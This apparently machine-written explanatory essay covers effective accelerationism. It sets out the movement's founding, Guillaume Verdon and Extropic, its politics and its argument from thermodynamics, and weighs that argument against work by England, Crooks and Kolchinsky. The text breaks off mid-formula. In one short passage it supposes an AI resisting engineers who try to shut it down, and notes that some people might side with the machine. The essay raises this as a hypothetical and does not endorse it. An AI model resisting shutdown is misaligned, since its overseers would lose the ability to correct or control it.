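# Effective accelerationism: its argument from thermodynamics and its stance on machines replacing humans

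## What effective accelerationism is and how it began

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in 2022. People who publicly adopt the label want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to develop as fast as possible. Many people in the technology business share that goal, but the founders of e/acc gave an unusual reason for it. They argued that physics favours civilisations that grow more intelligent and use more energy, and that people should help this process along.

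### The founding

Four pseudonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, launched the movement with a newsletter in May 2022. The first name is a joke on Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Nobody has found an earlier reference to e/acc, though it is unclear exactly how the idea arose. Beff Jezos described its origins in March 2023, in a live audio conversation that the website diyhpl.us transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said he had worked in physics, opened some anonymous accounts, and joined bayeslord and a few others who talked online about the meaning of life. He recalled that "we started ripping on EAs and AI safety", and that the group bonded over it.

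The Free Press calls the name e/acc "an intentional play on EA", or effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Many effective altruists came to think that advanced AI might wipe out humanity and that its makers should go slowly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) also explains the pun, but wrongly credits effective altruism to Sam Bankman-Fried, a famous member and donor whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. The other half of the name comes from accelerationism, an older school of thought whose best-known figure is the British philosopher Nick Land.

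On 10 July 2022, two months after the launch, Beff Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the fullest early statement of effective accelerationism. They described the list of several dozen points as "quickly put together", and it reads that way, moving from the origin of life to the regulation of technology in a couple of pages. It also refers readers to an "original post" by someone called Swarthy. Later adherents have nonetheless treated the *Notes* as close to a founding charter.

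### What the movement wants

Effective accelerationism makes the familiar libertarian demands for free markets, open competition and little regulation, but its argument for them is less familiar. Beff Jezos and bayeslord describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves those resources to wherever they are useful. They argue in the *Notes* that regulators see only part of this chaotic system and have to rely on simple models of it, so their rules tend to stamp out variety. In their view, a civilisation without variety has fewer experiments to learn from and, in the long run, adapts more slowly than a freer one would. They conclude that it is best to let the market find out what a new technology is good for.

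This argument has some merit against detailed central planning, but it supports speed less well. If nobody can forecast how a chaotic system will respond to a new rule, nobody can forecast how it will respond to a much more powerful AI either.

Effective accelerationism's long-range aim is to use more energy. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, speaks of climbing the "Kardashev gradient". The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. In the version now common, a Type I civilisation can use the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan added a formula for the values in between, K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, which puts it at about 0.73.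 Type I begins at 10¹⁶ watts, about 500 times as much. If power use grew by 2 percent a year, reaching Type I would take a little over three centuries.

Two terms from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, come up constantly in e/acc writing. One is entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can see of a system. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for entropy is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant. Suppose a partition confines a gas to the left half of a box. When the partition is removed, each molecule has twice as much room, so N molecules have 2ᴺ times as many possible arrangements, and the entropy rises by Nk ln 2. The gas will not gather on the left again, because arrangements with every molecule there are a vanishingly small fraction of the total. This is an example of the second law of thermodynamics, the principle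 that total entropy does not decrease. Entropy can fall in one place, such as the inside of a refrigerator, if it rises at least as much elsewhere.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. For a system at a constant temperature T, it is F = U − TS, where U is the total energy and S the entropy. Burning petrol conserves the total energy but leaves it in warm air, where hardly any of it can turn a wheel, so little free energy remains. Plants, animals and data centres all use free energy and give off heat. The founders built their argument on this fact, but the second law alone is far from enough to support their claim that the universe prefers better consumers of free energy.

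The movement disagrees with people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. NBC Chicago's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate* describes alignment as "the issue that AI might get out of control". Adherents generally think the danger of extinction is negligible. They also argue that if the danger were significant, a decentralised market would handle it better than a government could, because many AIs competing for customers would have to be useful to people and would keep one another in check.

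Adherents of effective accelerationism (e/acc) fear the concentration of power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, powerful enough to control everything below it. A singleton could be an AI that outgrew all its rivals or a government with a monopoly on AI. Many safety researchers dread an AI singleton, but adherents of e/acc worry more about a government one and suspect that safety rules would help to bring it about. They call their opponents "doomers" or "decels" (short for decelerationists).

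### Guillaume Verdon and Extropic

Beff Jezos stayed anonymous for about a year and a half, until Baker-White (2023) identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?*, a Forbes article dated 1 December. Verdon had studied at McGill and Waterloo and then worked at Google, where he contributed to TensorFlow Quantum, a software package for machine learning on quantum computers. Forbes matched details that Jezos had let slip against public facts about Verdon, and had Catalin Grigoras, a forensic specialist at the University of Colorado Denver, compare recordings of the two voices. Grigoras found it almost three million times more likely that the speaker was Verdon than that it was anyone else. Verdon did not contest the identification, and the next day he posted a photograph of himself under his own name.

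Forbes justified the report by citing the account's growing influence. Pirate Wires, a publication friendly to the technology industry, called it doxing (publishing a private person's identity against their will) and thought it absurd to treat a man with an early-stage startup and 50,000 followers as a public danger. Studio Dirt, which gave his follower count as 67,100, noted that e/acc calls itself leaderless but that Jezos was its most recognisable figure. Verdon told Forbes he was "just a gentle Canadian" and blamed his heated online persona on what the algorithms amplify.

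The report also mattered because it tied the movement's best-known voice to a company. Verdon had founded Extropic, which designs chips for AI, in 2022, the year e/acc began, with Trevor McCourt, a former colleague on the Google software. An ordinary chip uses energy to suppress the random jitter that heat causes in its circuits, so that every bit is reliably a 0 or a 1. Extropic's chips use the jitter. Their basic element, the "pbit", flickers between 0 and 1 with odds that a programmer can set, and a network of pbits settles into patterns that serve as samples from a probability distribution. Much of generative AI consists of drawing such samples, and Extropic expects to draw them with far less energy than the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of this work today.

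By the summer of 2026 Extropic had working prototypes but no mass-market product. According to its *From One to One Billion* (2026), the company has built dozens of desktop machines around its first chip and shipped them to early adopters. It has also finished designing a larger chip, the Z1, and sent it for manufacture. The Z1 holds 269,568 pbits on a die less than twelve millimetres on a side and draws less than a watt. Extropic plans to give customers early access in 2027. It advertises up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of a GPU for suitable workloads, but its figure is smaller for transformers, the design behind today's large language models and the most commercially important workload. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026), a research post of 4 September, reports gains of over 100 times for transformer-like models adapted to the chip, which would still be a very large saving if it held up in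 a data centre.

On 29 July 2026 the US Commerce Department signed letters of intent with seven semiconductor companies, including Extropic (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*). Extropic would receive up to $75 million, and the government would take a minority, non-controlling stake in return. Extropic (2026) describes the letter as non-binding and the funding as subject to further negotiation and project milestones.

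Verdon has a commercial interest in the cause he promotes. He sells hardware for AI, and he stands to gain if companies build more AI, build it sooner and face fewer rules. His company's pitch is also very nearly the e/acc creed. In the July statement, Verdon called energy the "binding constraint" on AI, and Extropic proposed to measure a nation's strength by the watts it generates multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. This overlap doesn't make the creed false, but it is a reason to check the argument rather than accept it on a physicist's authority. The company and the movement date from the same year, so the timing cannot settle which came first in Verdon's mind. Verdon has also welcomed the state as a prospective shareholder, which is a little awkward for the founder of a free-market movement.

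### Political reach

For its first year, e/acc was mostly an internet joke, though it came with a theory. In 2023, people began to identify with it publicly, some by putting "e/acc" next to their names online. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists some of the people it attracted: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator; Chris Prucha and Ciaran Lee, co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom; and the investor and former official Jim O'Neill. Baker-White counted several dozen prominent Silicon Valley figures who had begun to align with the movement. Andreessen called Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism" and published a manifesto that October with much the same message as e/acc.

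It is hard to say how much of the movement's thinking each of them accepted. The movement has no membership list, and a person's reasons for putting "e/acc" in a profile could range from agreeing with its argument from physics to disliking regulators.

Its visibility peaked in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back days later. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but The Free Press presented the affair as a contest between effective altruists and e/acc. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of both camps, wrote in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that "the accelerationists won". Besides overlooking the board's stated reason, this account is too simple because Altman was no convert to e/acc; his dealings with Jezos amounted to some joking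 on Twitter. The label had nevertheless reached Washington by that December, when the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned a defence conference against "effective acceleration": "You can't break things when you are talking about AI."

Eleven months later Donald Trump won the presidential election, and several technology executives welcomed the prospect of deregulation. Aaron Levie of the software company Box looked forward to less "red tape", and Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name. The alliance did not satisfy everyone, and 404 Media later published an article titled *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

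In late 2026 the movement's attitudes are easier to find in American public life than its name. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, reports that on 16 September an account linked to the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, posted a picture of Trump with a caption vowing that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". The post shows how far hostility to effective altruism has spread, but it is not evidence that anyone at the Pentagon has read the *Notes* or shares their philosophy. A day later Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, argued that once-fringe beliefs about superhuman AI, including the belief that building it as quickly as possible is a moral imperative, now help to sell shares in the largest companies. Maréchal is describing the industry's pitch to investors, which does not depend on the argument from thermodynamics.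 Verdon, who once ran an anonymous account, is now a chief executive who publicly thanks the Trump administration for its partnership.

### Two disputed questions

Supporters of the movement seem to differ on whether machines should replace humans. The *Notes* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", the substrate being the material a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon. Critics take that as indifference to whether humanity survives. But the same text attributes the wish to move intelligence out of the human form only to "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)", and many people who use the label seem to want ordinary things such as cheaper energy and longer lives.

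Adherents' views on whether machines should replace humans do not settle whom they would back if an AI came into conflict with the people responsible for it, for example by resisting engineers who tried to shut it down. Someone who looks forward to machine successors in the distant future could still want the engineers to win today, and a person could side with the machine despite caring only about human welfare, because they distrust whoever controls it.

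## How the movement argues from thermodynamics to faster technology

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord leave some of the connections between their points unstated. Put in order, their argument runs in eight steps from the origin of life to the regulation of AI. The first seven steps are factual claims, and the last is a value judgement.

1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation (physics). The term comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter under a steady supply of energy can drift into arrangements that absorbed and dissipated much energy as they formed. In Verdon and bayeslord's version, matter rearranges itself so as to extract energy from its surroundings, and spends that energy on preserving and copying its own arrangement.

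2. The universe favours matter that captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy (physics). Verdon and bayeslord say that it does so "exponentially", a word they take from theorems by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks on which England built. If the likelihood of a future grew as eˣ, where x stood for the energy dissipated on the way there, ten extra units of x would make that future about 22,000 times as likely. The England paper behind the claim is "Statistical Physics of Adaptation", according to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong.

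3. Evolution follows as a special case (biology). If the universe favours whatever consumes free energy fastest, two consumers are better than one, and an arrangement of matter that can copy itself will soon have many. Verdon and bayeslord think this explains why living things reproduce. They regard natural selection as the general preference for energy capture, applied to things that make copies.

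4. Intelligence is a faster kind of adaptation (biology). A species adapts over many generations, but an animal that recognises patterns can adapt within its own lifetime, for instance by learning where the food is. Selection favours this ability because it brings in resources. Verdon and bayeslord also "posit" that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, rather as water turns to ice at a certain temperature. They later use this idea to dismiss the fear of "zombie" machines that think but feel nothing, which they expect conscious rivals to outcompete.

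5. Firms and states are organisms of a larger kind (economics). As "meta-organisms" made up of many people, they face selection too. A company that makes something useful earns money and can grow, while a company that doesn't will shrink or close. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that selection favours the institutions that serve civilisation as a whole.

6. Capitalism is a form of intelligence (economics). A brain notices something useful and directs the body towards it, and markets do something similar for a civilisation. When copper runs short its price rises, and miners, recyclers and engineers respond without anyone having to direct them. A footnote credits the idea to Nick Land. Land, in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes unrestrained capitalism as "a positive feedback circuit", a process whose results strengthen their own cause. A thermostat does the reverse,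 pulling a room back to a set temperature. The movement's word for markets and technology, seen as one self-reinforcing process, is techno-capital.

7. Central control makes a civilisation worse at adapting (economics, with a premise from biology). The premise is Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, which Verdon and bayeslord extend to companies and technologies. Their complaint that regulators have too little information invites the reply that better surveillance could supply it. They answer that even a state that saw everything would have to squeeze it into models simple enough for humans to understand. Hierarchies have other weaknesses too, in their view: information decays on its way up, and whoever corrupts the top controls everything beneath it.

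8. People should therefore speed the process up (value judgement). One goal of e/acc, Verdon and bayeslord write, is to "help its acceleration rather than attempt to decelerate it". In practice this means leaving new technologies to the market, building more capable AI and looking for energy beyond the Earth, since most of the universe's free energy lies elsewhere.

### From what the universe favours to what people should do

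The value judgement comes earlier in the *Notes* than in this list. Verdon and bayeslord describe in one point how capitalism captures energy for the growth of civilisation, and in the next they say that e/acc wants to help. They do not argue that this growth is good, and they turn to variance and regulation only afterwards. Further down, they again move from describing a process to adopting it as a goal when they speak of following the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

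Predicting which futures are likely does not establish which one people should work for, so the argument also needs a premise about value. Verdon supplied one in a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He said thermodynamic adaptation produced humanity, and "that process is good and we should keep it going". He called this the core thesis of e/acc. He reasoned that life and consciousness are a precious state of matter, and that people who cherish them have a responsibility to expand them because the options are to "grow or die".

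The argument is much tighter when it starts from an explicit value, that life and intelligence are worth preserving. Verdon hopes his listeners already share this value, and this version doesn't require the universe to have goals. The next steps rest on physics and biology. Life and intelligence last only as long as they capture free energy and adapt to changing surroundings, and a civilisation that stands still will sooner or later meet something it can't handle, such as a large asteroid. So anyone who wants life and intelligence to last should want civilisation to grow, and should want the technology that growth requires.

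If growth is so overwhelmingly likely, a movement to promote it seems unnecessary. Verdon told Fridman that the physics is statistical and that civilisation is not on "stiff rails". On this reading, thermodynamics makes some futures more likely than others but does not determine what happens to any one civilisation, so a particular country or species can still fail.

Verdon also thinks that a belief can make what it describes more likely, and he calls such a belief "hyperstition". For example, someone who expects a new kind of computer to work may found a company to build it. Verdon told Fridman that, under the laws of physics, the future will be better "statistically, and we can make it so". He said he started the movement to spread optimism because he thought the pessimism he saw online around 2021 and 2022 was making a bad future more likely.

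### The 2026 restatement

By 2026 Verdon had rebuilt the argument around persistence. That July the podcast Manifold released a long interview with him, recorded in Berkeley for the documentary *Machine God*. The host, Steve Hsu, is a theoretical physicist and plainly sympathetic. When Hsu asked him to define e/acc, Verdon called it a framework, built up from physics, for describing what is good and moral.

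Verdon starts from the fact that some systems last and others don't. To last, a system has to predict its surroundings well enough to avoid whatever would destroy it. Its surroundings include other systems with the same problem, and as they grow more complex they become harder to predict, so each has to become smarter to keep up. This takes energy, so the systems that last will also be good at capturing free energy. Verdon concludes that progress has a direction. He calls it inevitable and ties it to the arrow of time, the difference between past and future that shows in the growth of total entropy.

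Verdon takes much of this from Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist whose "free energy principle" describes how brains and other living systems hold themselves together. The name is confusing, because Friston's quantity is not a store of energy. It is variational free energy, which measures how badly an organism's model of the world fits what its senses tell it:

F = E_q[−ln p(o, s)] − H[q]

Here o is what the organism observes and s is the hidden state of the world that caused the observation. The organism's model, p, gives the probability of o and s occurring together, and q is its current guess about s. E_q is an average over that guess, and H[q] is its entropy, or how spread out it is. Like F = U − TS, the formula is an energy-like term minus an entropy term, which explains its name.

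F can never fall below −ln p(o), which Friston calls surprise. An observation with a probability of one in two under the model has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 6.9. An organism that keeps F low therefore avoids situations that are very improbable under its model, such as a body temperature of 30°C for a human. It can lower F by revising its guess about the world or by acting on the world, for example by putting on a coat. Friston calls this combination of perception and action active inference, and *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) proposes it as a foundation for robots.

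*A thermoinformational formulation for the description of neuropsychological systems* (2025) explains that minimising variational free energy leads an organism to states that its model expects, whereas minimising thermodynamic free energy moves a system towards thermal equilibrium, and an animal in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. Verdon's argument uses both quantities. An organism keeps its variational free energy low by predicting well, and it powers its predictions with thermodynamic free energy captured from outside. On Manifold, Verdon described the two as correlated. He also said that he had teamed up with people from Friston's lab and hoped to set out his ideas more carefully in peer-reviewed papers.

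Verdon gives knowledge a special place in this scheme. He told Hsu that free energy is "energy minus entropy" and that knowledge about the world increases it. A standard example from physics is a box at temperature T that contains a single gas molecule. Someone who knows which half of the box the molecule is in can slide in a partition and let the molecule push it like a piston. This converts up to kT ln 2 of heat into work, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Without that one bit of knowledge, they could get no work from the molecule. Verdon's early research concerned a stranger case of the same effect. He explained to Fridman that measuring empty space in one place can reveal enough about its quantum fluctuations to let someone extract a little energy in another.

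Verdon also uses active inference to explain why hyperstition should work. He reasons that if brains act to make their predictions come true, people who dwell on an AI catastrophe will steer towards one. He compares them to virologists who study how to make a virus more dangerous and then let one escape. He recommends thinking about good outcomes and building towards those instead.

### Free energy capture as a measure of progress

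Verdon wants to measure progress by something other than pleasure and suffering. He opposes hedonic utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best action produces the most pleasure and the least pain. He associates it with effective altruism, though he says he isn't sure that all effective altruists believe it.

Verdon describes pleasure and pain as a "biased and noisy estimator" of persistence. Pain warns an animal that it might die, and the misery of a break-up, he suggests, reflects a lower chance of passing on one's genes. A person who maximises pleasure will end up exploiting the estimator's errors, as with slot machines, TikTok and "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. Verdon would rather maximise persistence itself and judge the result by how much free energy a civilisation captures.

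He prefers energy to other measures because he thinks it is objective and hard to manipulate. He told Fridman that gross domestic product is unsuitable because it is counted in a currency whose value changes. In the Manifold interview, he suggested judging a life form by how much energy it uses to maintain its state and by how long it lasts. He calls how long it lasts its "coherence time", a term from quantum physics for how long a quantum state survives, and says he is trying to maximise this for civilisation. For whole civilisations, he uses the Kardashev scale as the measure of how much free energy they capture and put towards survival and growth.

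Hsu illustrated the idea with a thought experiment, which Verdon accepted. Aliens who visited the solar system today would find cities, satellites and a probe or two beyond it. If they returned much later, they might find humanity's descendants capturing half the Sun's energy. That would be about 1.9 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly ten trillion times what humanity uses now, and would score 2.03 on Sagan's version of the scale. The aliens would count this as enormous progress without asking whether anyone was happy. Hsu remarked that this was quite a different goal from "ape happiness". Verdon agreed, but added that people need not leave their brains behind. He pointed out that the cleverest humans run on 20 watts, far less than the largest AI models need.

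Late in the interview, Verdon described a civilisation's total intelligence, calculated in the same way as Extropic's measure of national strength, as "the ultimate good". Total intelligence differs somewhat from energy capture. If a new chip did the same computation with a ten-thousandth of the power, a civilisation could become much more intelligent without capturing any more energy. In Verdon's view, the two are linked because intelligence helps a civilisation find energy, which it needs to run that intelligence.

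Verdon describes discovery as a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random but at a steady average rate. If each of N minds has λ important insights a year on average, together they have Nλ. Twice as many minds would make discoveries twice as fast, and AI is the quickest way to add minds. His example is nuclear fusion, which very clever physicists have not yet mastered. He thinks enough applied intelligence would solve it, and fusion could then power more intelligence.

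### What changed after 2022

Verdon now uses a different argument to reach the same conclusion as in 2022. The original argument drew on England's work and treated the production of entropy as part of what the universe favours. Verdon still held this view in December 2023, when he told Fridman that the universe "wants to produce more entropy" and that life is good at producing it. In the Manifold interview, he draws on Friston instead and mentions neither England nor dissipative adaptation. In this version, energy matters because it allows things to last, and the entropy they give off no longer plays a part.

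Verdon also appeals more directly to self-interest than he did in 2022, when he and bayeslord asked people to side with a tendency of the universe. His 2026 slogan is "accelerate or die", which he explains by saying that genes and ideas all compete to persist. He argues that people who build useful technology tie their families, companies or ideas to whatever is going to thrive, while those who retreat to a bunker remove themselves from the gene pool and the culture. He still makes the larger moral claim, too. In defining e/acc, he moves from the factual claim that lasting things accumulate free energy to the value judgment that intelligence, knowledge and energy capture are "all good things", as quickly as the earlier version moved from fact to value.

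Verdon has softened on central control, though he still holds that variance limits how fast anything can adapt. Hsu suggested to him that worried people would happily accept variance if they could minimise the risk of a disaster for humanity. Verdon replied that they "can't make that trade", because unforeseen inventions also come from the extremes. But he also said that he used to want no centralisation at all and now thinks some balance is important. He reasons that because little information reaches the top of a society, the top should send only a few broad instructions back down, as the Federal Reserve does when it makes a single choice and leaves the rest to companies. He accepts that AI may need some regulation, but he thinks nothing proposed so far has the right scope, and for now he would have none.

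The movement's forecast has also become less dramatic. The *Notes* refer to hastening a "technocapital singularity", the limit towards which the whole process tends. By the end of 2023 Verdon doubted that growth would ever become infinite in a finite time, and expected long exponential growth limited by the laws of physics. In 2026 he compared reaching human-level AI to crossing the horizon of a black hole. A distant observer sees something extraordinary happen at the horizon, but a traveller falling through it notices nothing special. He argued that human-level AI likewise looks like a sharp break only because people measure intelligence against their own. He expects AI to keep advancing past that point, first to robots that can handle ordinary physical objects, then to biology, and eventually to the control of matter at the quantum scale.

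## What the physics shows

The exponential in the movement's argument comes from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It applies to anything in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature T, such as a flask in a water bath. Suppose the contents of the flask go from one arrangement to another and release heat Q into the water on the way. The odds of that path, compared with the same path run backwards, are

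P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* uses a billiard table to show how lopsided these odds are. A cue ball rolling at one metre per second has about 0.085 joules of energy, and friction turns all of it into heat in the cloth. In principle the ball could start rolling again, if the atoms of the cloth all happened to push it the right way. But 0.085 joules is about 2 × 10¹⁹ times kT, so stopping is likelier than its reversal by a factor of e raised to the power of 2 × 10¹⁹.

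The relation also covers driven systems, meaning those on which something outside keeps doing work, as when a machine shakes the flask. (In the reversed case the shaking has to run backwards too.)

Crooks compared a process with its own reversal. The e/acc argument depends on comparing two different futures, such as a planet with a large civilisation and one without, and the Crooks relation alone does not provide that comparison. England, then at MIT, worked towards one, starting with things that copy themselves.

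### A floor on the cost of copying

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, compared a state containing one replicator and its raw materials with a later state containing two replicators. In a short time dt, the replicator makes a copy with probability g dt, and the new copy turns back into raw materials with probability δ dt. The ratio g/δ therefore shows how much likelier copying is than its reversal. England averaged the Crooks relation over all the microscopic paths between the two states, which turns the equation into an inequality:

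Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Δs is the total entropy produced in making one copy, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If g is a million times δ, each copy produces at least ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 units. Making the ratio of g to δ ten times larger raises this minimum by only 2.3 units. These amounts are tiny, since a cell gets about 20 units' worth of free energy from a single molecule of ATP, its usual fuel.

England's result sets only the minimum entropy a replicator has to produce. A replicator could produce a thousand times more and grow no faster. The minimum depends only on the ratio of its copying rate to its decay rate. A replicator that makes 10 copies an hour and decays at a rate of 0.00001 an hour has a minimum of 13.8 units. One that makes 1,000 copies an hour and decays at a rate of 0.001 an hour has the same minimum, but its population grows at a hundred times the rate.

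England did draw one conclusion that suits the movement. If two replicators are equally durable, and building them changes the entropy of their materials equally, the one that gives off more heat per copy has the higher maximum growth rate. But he added that a replicator can also raise its maximum by being simpler or by falling apart more easily. His example was a laboratory RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour and lasts about four years. He estimated that the copying reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and it actually releases about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, which would raise the minimum to 16, more than the reaction can provide, so DNA could not copy itself in this way at this speed.

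England also made an estimate for *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that can divide every 20 minutes. He needed the probability that a newly made cell would turn back into food, which nobody has ever seen happen. As a generous substitute, he used the probability that all of the cell's roughly 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold its proteins together, would break spontaneously. Each bond lasts about 600 years. He calculated a minimum heat output of roughly 42 units per bond. A dividing bacterium gives off about 220, so England concluded that *E. coli* produces less than six times the minimum. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, his 2012 preprint, had put the figure below three, before he refined his model of how a growing cell might disintegrate.

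England admired *E. coli* for wasting so little energy, which is not obviously what we would expect if the universe favored dissipation for its own sake. He also thought thermodynamics might allow the bacterium to grow "dramatically faster" while giving off the same heat. In practice, other things probably limit its growth, such as the speed of the ribosomes that assemble its proteins.

Even this modest floor may be of little use for understanding living things. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) accepts England's general framework but objects to the usual reading of δ. In the derivation, δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from, and bacteria do not die by turning back into sugar and oxygen. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* die per generation. When Kolchinsky put that rate into the formula, the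 floor came to 7.6 units. The bacterium produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹, more than 40 billion times as much.

Kolchinsky also argues that no replicator could behave as the formula assumes. An existing copy that speeds up a reaction must speed it up in both directions. If copies help raw materials turn into copies, they also help copies turn back into raw materials, so each copy reverts faster as the population grows. England's δ, by contrast, is a fixed rate per copy. When Kolchinsky extended the derivation to a population of n, the minimum entropy produced per birth became ln(g/δ) + ln n. With a million copies present, each birth would have to produce 13.8 more units of entropy, even though its chemistry had not changed. If the population could grow without limit, so could the required entropy. This doesn't challenge the second law of thermodynamics, but it makes it unlikely that an organism's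 reproductive success can be inferred from its heat output.

### What decides between two futures

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, took up the question that the e/acc argument depends on, namely which of two possible outcomes a driven system is likelier to reach. Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, give a compact version of the answer. For a system that starts at x and could end up at y or z,

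P(x→y) / P(x→z) = A × B × C

A = e^(−(E_y − E_z)/kT)

B = P*(y→x) / P*(z→x)

C = ⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩ for x→z, divided by ⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩ for x→y

Factor A is about energy. Other things being equal, a system is more likely to end up in a lower-energy state, much as a ball comes to rest in a valley.

Factor B describes kinetic accessibility, or how easily the system can get from one state to another in the time available. P* is the probability of returning to x with the drive running in reverse. An outcome is more likely if it is easier to undo, because a low barrier makes it easier to move in both directions.

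Factor C reflects how much energy the system dissipates on its way to the outcome. W is the work the system absorbs from the drive along the way, and the angle brackets mark an average over the possible paths. An outcome is more likely if the system reliably absorbs a lot of work along the paths to it and then gives that work off as heat.

Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three hollows in a row, separated by walls 10 kT high. The drive makes the left-hand hollow and the wall next to it rise and fall together. When they are at their lowest, the particle has to climb only 5 kT to go left but 10 kT to go right, so it is e⁵, or about 150, times more likely to go left. Moving into the lowered hollow releases 5 kT of heat. The drive doesn't make it any easier to return, because the wall always stands 10 kT above the bottom of that hollow.

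England called this tendency dissipative adaptation, and the movement's word "exponentially" comes from it. Suppose y and z have the same energy, but every path to y absorbs 10 kT more work. The difference in dissipation alone would make y about 22,000 times more likely than z. But if a barrier also makes the return from y 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times less likely than the return from z, y becomes about 150 times less likely than z. "Exponentially" fairly describes the effect of dissipation, but it holds for the overall outcome only if the other factors are equal.

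Perunov and colleagues argued that a large collection of particles has so many possible arrangements that many of them should match in energy and accessibility. Dissipation history would then determine which of those are more likely. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it has to be tested in each system. It is much less plausible for two futures of a civilisation, which are unlikely to be equally easy to reach.

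High dissipation doesn't by itself make factor C large, either. Suppose half the paths to an outcome absorb no work and the other half absorb 40 kT. The average is 20 kT, but paths that absorb little work dominate the average of e^(−W/kT), so factor C is only as large as if every path absorbed 0.7 kT. Perunov and colleagues stressed that their theory therefore does not predict that systems maximise average dissipation. A driven system can also dissipate energy while cycling through the same states, with no net change.

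The formula also concerns work that a system absorbed in the past. Verdon and bayeslord write about matter that has become better at capturing energy, as though a system that absorbed work in the past must be good at absorbing it. England's group tested this assumption.

### Twenty particles and some springs

Kachman and colleagues simulated 20 particles that could move along a line and form springy bonds with one another. The bonds formed and broke at random, and the particles could be connected in roughly 10³⁹ ways. A steady back-and-forth force shook one particle. Every network of springs has its own natural frequencies and absorbs the most work when shaken at one of them. The researchers tested whether the particles would end up in networks with a natural frequency that matched the shaking.

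In the first version, a stretched bond was less likely to break than a relaxed one. The particles drifted towards networks whose natural frequency matched the force's, and across a wide range of frequencies they absorbed more work than random networks would have. These matching networks swung more widely and stretched their bonds further, which made the bonds last longer.

The group then changed one rule, so that a stretched bond was more likely to snap. Networks that resonated with the driving force broke apart. Those that remained were out of resonance with it and absorbed less work than undriven networks would have. Kachman and colleagues call them the "shattered" remnants of structures that had once resonated.

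Both results fit dissipative adaptation, since in both the particles reached their final state by absorbing work. But only the first fits the movement's claim, and it depends on an unusual rule. Kachman and colleagues acknowledge that strained bonds between real atoms would be expected to break sooner. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* presented the first tests of England's idea as apparently showing "how order can arise from nothing". The second result got less publicity, but it matters at least as much to anyone hoping that the universe tends to produce bigger energy users.

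Physicists have continued to study the hypothesis. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) examines both tendencies in quantum systems, and *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) applies the hypothesis to another quantum model. People who want to build things this way have found that they must also control how a driven system dissipates energy. According to *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026), which studies tiny self-propelled particles, the system otherwise tends to form random components that are poorly adapted to their environment.

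### Why thermodynamics does not set the pace

Chemists separate the question of which way a reaction tends to go from the question of how fast it goes. Thermodynamics answers the first and kinetics the second. Hydrogen and oxygen release about 96 kT of free energy for every molecule of water they form, yet a mixture of the two can sit at room temperature for years. The molecules have to get over an energy barrier before they can react. To a good approximation, the rate is

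rate = r₀ e^(−B/kT)

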